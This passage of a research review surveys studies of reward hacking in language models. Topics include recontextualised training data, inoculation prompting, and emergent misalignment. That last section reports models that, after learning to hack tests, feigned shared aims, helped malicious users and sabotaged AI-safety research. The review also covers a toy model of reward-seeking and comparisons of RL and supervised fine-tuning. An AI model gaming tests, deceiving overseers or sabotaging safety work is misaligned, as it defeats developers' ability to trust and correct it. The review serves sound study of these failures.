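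Such data can increase hacking by making a model aim to pass the tests more often. Suppose a model originally aims to pass the tests in 10 per cent of its traces and hacks in half of those, giving a hack rate of 5 per cent. If training raises the 10 per cent to 32 and the model still hacks in half of those traces, the hack rate rises to 16 per cent. Under the same assumptions, a model that started at 80 per cent would also end at 32, and its hack rate would fall from 40 per cent to 16. But every trace in the training data that aims to pass the tests ends honestly, so training could also lower the share of such traces that end in a hack, even to zero. Whether the first model hacks more or less after training depends on which of the two figures changes faster.

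The results for other models are consistent with this. The same recontextualised data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before this training. In every model, training on this data led to more hacking than training with the original prompt.

The experiment shows that correct labels for the final answers are not always enough to prevent hacking. The suspicious reasoning came from a prompt that the researchers removed before training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning samples and trains with the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that correct labels fail there. The researchers tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have shown whether the effect depends on the reasoning. They think the mechanism is almost certainly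 not why leading models hack today.

Turner takes the result as support for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A reader replied that the result supports only the weaker claim that the update makes the written reasoning more likely, which it could do by strengthening a different internal computation from the one that originally produced the text.

Azarbal and colleagues later used the same mechanism in reverse. They sampled answers using prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trained the model on those answers paired with prompts that tolerate it.

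### Inoculation prompting

Including a leading prompt in training may contain a behaviour that could spread if the prompt were hidden. In inoculation prompting, each training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the prompts used after training do not. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English if the instruction was missing, but still often used capitals.

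Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. If the model would start an answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time, a Spanish label raises the logit of that start by 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 95 per cent, the label raises the logit by only 0.05. The effect resembles gradient starvation, with the instruction as the stronger feature.

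They tested this explanation by first teaching a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, so the learned association was not always enough.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on reward hacking, a misleading correlation in restaurant reviews, flattery and toxic replies. In one test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on programs that hard-coded the expected result. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, presumably because it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions.

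Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, the model with the hard-coded programs, no prompt produced any hacking before training, yet some prompts worked well. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on surprise, unless the prompts raised the probability of hacking by too little to show up in samples. Small changes in wording also mattered, as when replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in one instruction about flattery made it much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that inoculation prompts often failed to draw out the behaviour they described.

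### The same hack with and without permission

Both of these studies used supervised training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reinforcement learning, using coding environments from Anthropic's model training. Either the model's prompt or synthetic documents from its earlier training described a few hacks, such as ending the program before any tests could run.

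Once the model had learned to hack, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and, in 12 per cent of trials of one test, tried to sabotage research on AI safety. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still hacked more than 99 per cent of the time.

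A successful hack earned the same reward with either prompt, so the size of the reward can't explain the difference. A model may learn to disregard instructions in general when it hacks against them, and is less likely to learn this when it hacks with permission.

Three later studies tried to reproduce the effect with openly available models:

- Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with wrong tests.
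- Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters at the UK AI Security Institute.
- Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, without telling them about any hacks.

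| Study | Misalignment after learning to hack | Effect of permission to hack |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Strong across all tests | Large reduction |
| Jose and Stastny | Clear increase | Close to models that never hacked |
| Golechha and colleagues | Uneven across tests and models | No clear benefit |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Almost none | Not tested |

Jose and Stastny's result is the clearest of the three replications, with five training runs per condition. Golechha and colleagues tested permission to hack on only one 7-billion-parameter model. When the prompt contained hints about the hacks, their most misaligned runs averaged only 4.0 to 6.4 per cent misaligned behaviour. The rate reached 12.8 per cent in models that had learned about the hacks from documents, largely because of one test in which the model could frame a colleague for misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov told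 a model that had already learned to hack that hacking was evil, the opposite of permission. The model hacked less for a short time, then resumed, and showed no broader misalignment.

The missing documents may explain part of Yudelson and Ivanov's result, because documents about reward hacking could teach a model to see it as a single trait with a bad reputation. Jose and Stastny tried to use such documents for the opposite purpose, training Llama on about 56,000 texts that presented hacking as a helpful way to find faults. The model then spoke well of hacking, even under hostile questioning, but became more misaligned when it learned to hack. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The views it expressed about hacking before it learned to hack therefore did not predict how it would generalise.

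The balance between reward and the KL penalty may also affect how a model learns to reason. With a penalty weight of 0.02, Golechha and colleagues' models more often wrote as if solving the problem honestly and then hacked anyway. Without the penalty, the models were more open about the hack in their reasoning, and misalignment was somewhat higher. The researchers caution that these results come from only two pairs of runs.

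### Behaviour tied to the training prompt

A model that has learned to misbehave only with permission can still misbehave when a prompt resembles that permission. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in several supervised experiments in *Conditional misalignment*. In one, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. Models trained without an inoculation prompt called themselves Hitler in 31 per cent of tests. Most models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so when tested without a system prompt, but the rate was close to 100 per cent when they were tested with that prompt. They also often called themselves Hitler when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

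Inoculation prompting resembles conditional training with good and bad tags, but an inoculation prompt controls behaviour less precisely than a tag because ordinary requests can share words with it. Tests without such wording can therefore make an inoculated model look safer than it is.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026), an essay on the Alignment Forum, uses a mathematical model to examine when training would favour reasoning about the grader, the most general of the three possible lessons. It divides rollouts into reward-seeking ones, in which the language model reasons about how to obtain reward and acts accordingly, and ones in which it relies on local skill, meaning habits that suit the particular task.

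Let $p$ be the probability of a reward-seeking rollout, $s_r$ the average reward of such rollouts and $s_l$ the average reward of the rest. The expected reward is

$$J = p\,s_r+(1-p)\,s_l.$$

The difference $s_r-s_l$ is the skill gap. The model writes the three quantities as sigmoids, $p=\sigma(z)$, $s_r=\sigma(u)$ and $s_l=\sigma(v)$, so each lies between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent on $J$ then gives

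$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dz}{dt} &= \alpha_z\,p(1-p)\,(s_r-s_l),\\
\frac{du}{dt} &= \alpha_r\,p\,s_r(1-s_r),\\
\frac{dv}{dt} &= \alpha_l\,(1-p)\,s_l(1-s_l).
\end{aligned}$$

The learnabilities $\alpha$ are constants that set how fast training changes each quantity. Reward-seeking becomes more common only while it earns more reward than local skill. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so a rarely used one improves slowly.

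In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with a large enough skill advantage and local skill does not catch up too quickly. It can also become dominant without an initial advantage if its skill improves fast enough.

Transfer is the part of an improvement in one environment that carries over to another. With $N$ similar environments and a transfer of $C$ between any two, the learnability becomes

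$$\alpha\,\big[1+(N-1)\,C\big].$$

Skills specific to one environment transfer little by definition, so training on more environments hardly speeds up learning them. Reasoning about the grader may help in every environment. If it does, each new environment speeds up learning of this shared strategy but not of the local skills that compete with it.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose local skill starts at 0.5 and does not transfer, reward-seeking skill stays at 0.8, and $\alpha_z=\alpha_l=1$. Write $k$ for the factor $1+(N-1)C$ that applies to reward-seeking. While $p$ is small, it grows at a rate of about $k\,p^2(s_r-s_l)$, and integrating from its starting value $p_0$ gives

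$$\frac1{p_0}-\frac1{p(t)} \approx k\int_0^t (s_r-s_l)\,dt.$$

Local skill closes the gap after 6.5 units of time, when the integral has reached 0.83. Reward-seeking therefore takes off only if $0.83\,k$ exceeds about $1/p_0$. With a transfer of 0.5, this requires about 240 environments if 1 per cent of rollouts are reward-seeking at first, and about 2,400 if only 0.1 per cent are.

The essay's simulations, which also let reward-seeking skill improve, show a similar trade-off. Plotting the number of environments needed against the initial probability of reward-seeking on logarithmic scales gives a roughly straight line, whether or not the environments differ from one another. Only the slopes of these lines are meaningful, because the simulations adjust the distances between environments to keep the numbers manageable.

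### Reward size in the toy model

The toy model has no separate term for the size of the reward. In a single environment, multiplying all rewards by ten would only make training ten times as fast, as in plain gradient ascent.

If one of many environments gave rewards ten times as large, it would push behaviour in the others towards reward-seeking ten times as hard, but local skill would close its skill gap in a tenth of the time. In the rough calculation, the total push stays the same. A tenfold reward therefore does not have the effect of ten additional environments, because local skill has to close each environment's gap separately. Rewarding exploitation of the grader more than honest work would matter more, because this widens the skill gap itself.

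These results follow from the equations, and nobody has measured them in a language model. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the sharp division between two kinds of rollout and the lack of transfer between the two skills. One reader objected that the model leaves out the difficulty of learning to seek reward. If reward-seeking still depends on local skill in each environment, training might simply improve that skill. Reward-seeking in this sense is also not necessarily harmful, since a language model that thinks about what a good grader would want might behave well.

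### Do varied environments produce reward-seekers?

Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment comes closest to testing the prediction about variety. They trained their models on a wide range of hackable coding environments, many of which required different hacks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before looking for a hack. In new environments, both models tried to hack, and succeeded, more often than before training.

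The models' habit of reward hacking carried over only partly to new situations. They usually tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, they could have found the file containing the reward function by searching the computer. They rarely looked, but they used the file the few times they found it. They also hacked much less outside software engineering. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a broad set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive for reward.

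This doesn't refute the toy model, because nobody varied the number of environments while holding everything else constant. Nearly all the environments involved software, so there may have been little transfer to other kinds of task. Training also included a slight length penalty, which could discourage a long search for exploits. *Physics of RL* explicitly leaves such penalties out of its analysis.

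Researchers also disagree about whether a greater variety of reward hacks makes broader misalignment more likely. Golechha and colleagues expect variety to prevent memorisation and so produce a more general tendency. Yudelson and Ivanov think the opposite is possible, because a model with a few universal hacks might learn that it is a "reward hacker", while one with many might learn only when to use each.

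### Reward training and supervised fine-tuning

A model trained with reinforcement learning may also generalise differently because it learns from its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an already trained model on labelled examples, usually uses answers from people or another model. Comparisons of the two methods therefore often change both whether reward is used and where the answers come from.

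Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a model on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules. In the text version of the navigation task, for instance, the model was trained with compass directions and tested with "left" and "right". The table gives percentage accuracy under the changed rules.

| Task, text version | Before either method | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
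|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |

The supervised models had evidently learned to apply the old rules whatever the prompt said. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin et al., 2025) attributes much of this failure to training prompts that never varied. In its experiments on the card game and on Sokoban, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning when the data combined varied prompts with worked reasoning. The gap between the methods therefore depends heavily on the supervised data.

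*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) examines how much earlier ability a model loses when it learns a new task. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same level of success on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task, regardless of the training method.

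A small example shows why training on a model's own answers tends to keep this divergence low. Suppose the original model gives correct answer A 8 per cent of the time, correct answer B 2 per cent of the time and wrong answers otherwise. For any new policy $\pi$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)+\log\frac{1}{0.1},$$

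where $\pi_0$ is the original policy. The smallest possible value is 2.30, for a model that keeps the original proportions and gives A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. Filtering the original model's answers and imitating the correct ones leads to exactly this policy. A policy gradient favours the more common answer even more strongly, but even if the model ended up giving only A, the divergence would be 2.53. Supervised labels that always say B lead to a divergence of 3.91.

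The benefit in this example comes from the source of the answers, and reward only determines which of them to keep. The experiments in *RL's Razor* also suggest this. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely. A method that made wrong answers from a fixed dataset less likely caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training. In a small test problem, supervised labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

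Dubiński and colleagues instead separated the two factors by training without reward. They trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Either GPT-4.1 itself or another model, Qwen3-32B, had written these answers with an inoculation prompt. They discarded every answer containing a word that begins with "a", so that GPT-4.1 would have something to learn from its own answers.

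When tested with the same inoculation prompt as in training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 per cent after training on Qwen's. With a harmless or opposite version of the prompt, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. In a similar test, training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. The source of the training answers can therefore affect how a model generalises even when training uses no reward, though the effect varies between models.

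Reward also matters, even when the model generates all the answers itself, as in the reinforcement learning stage of the TravelPlanner experiments.
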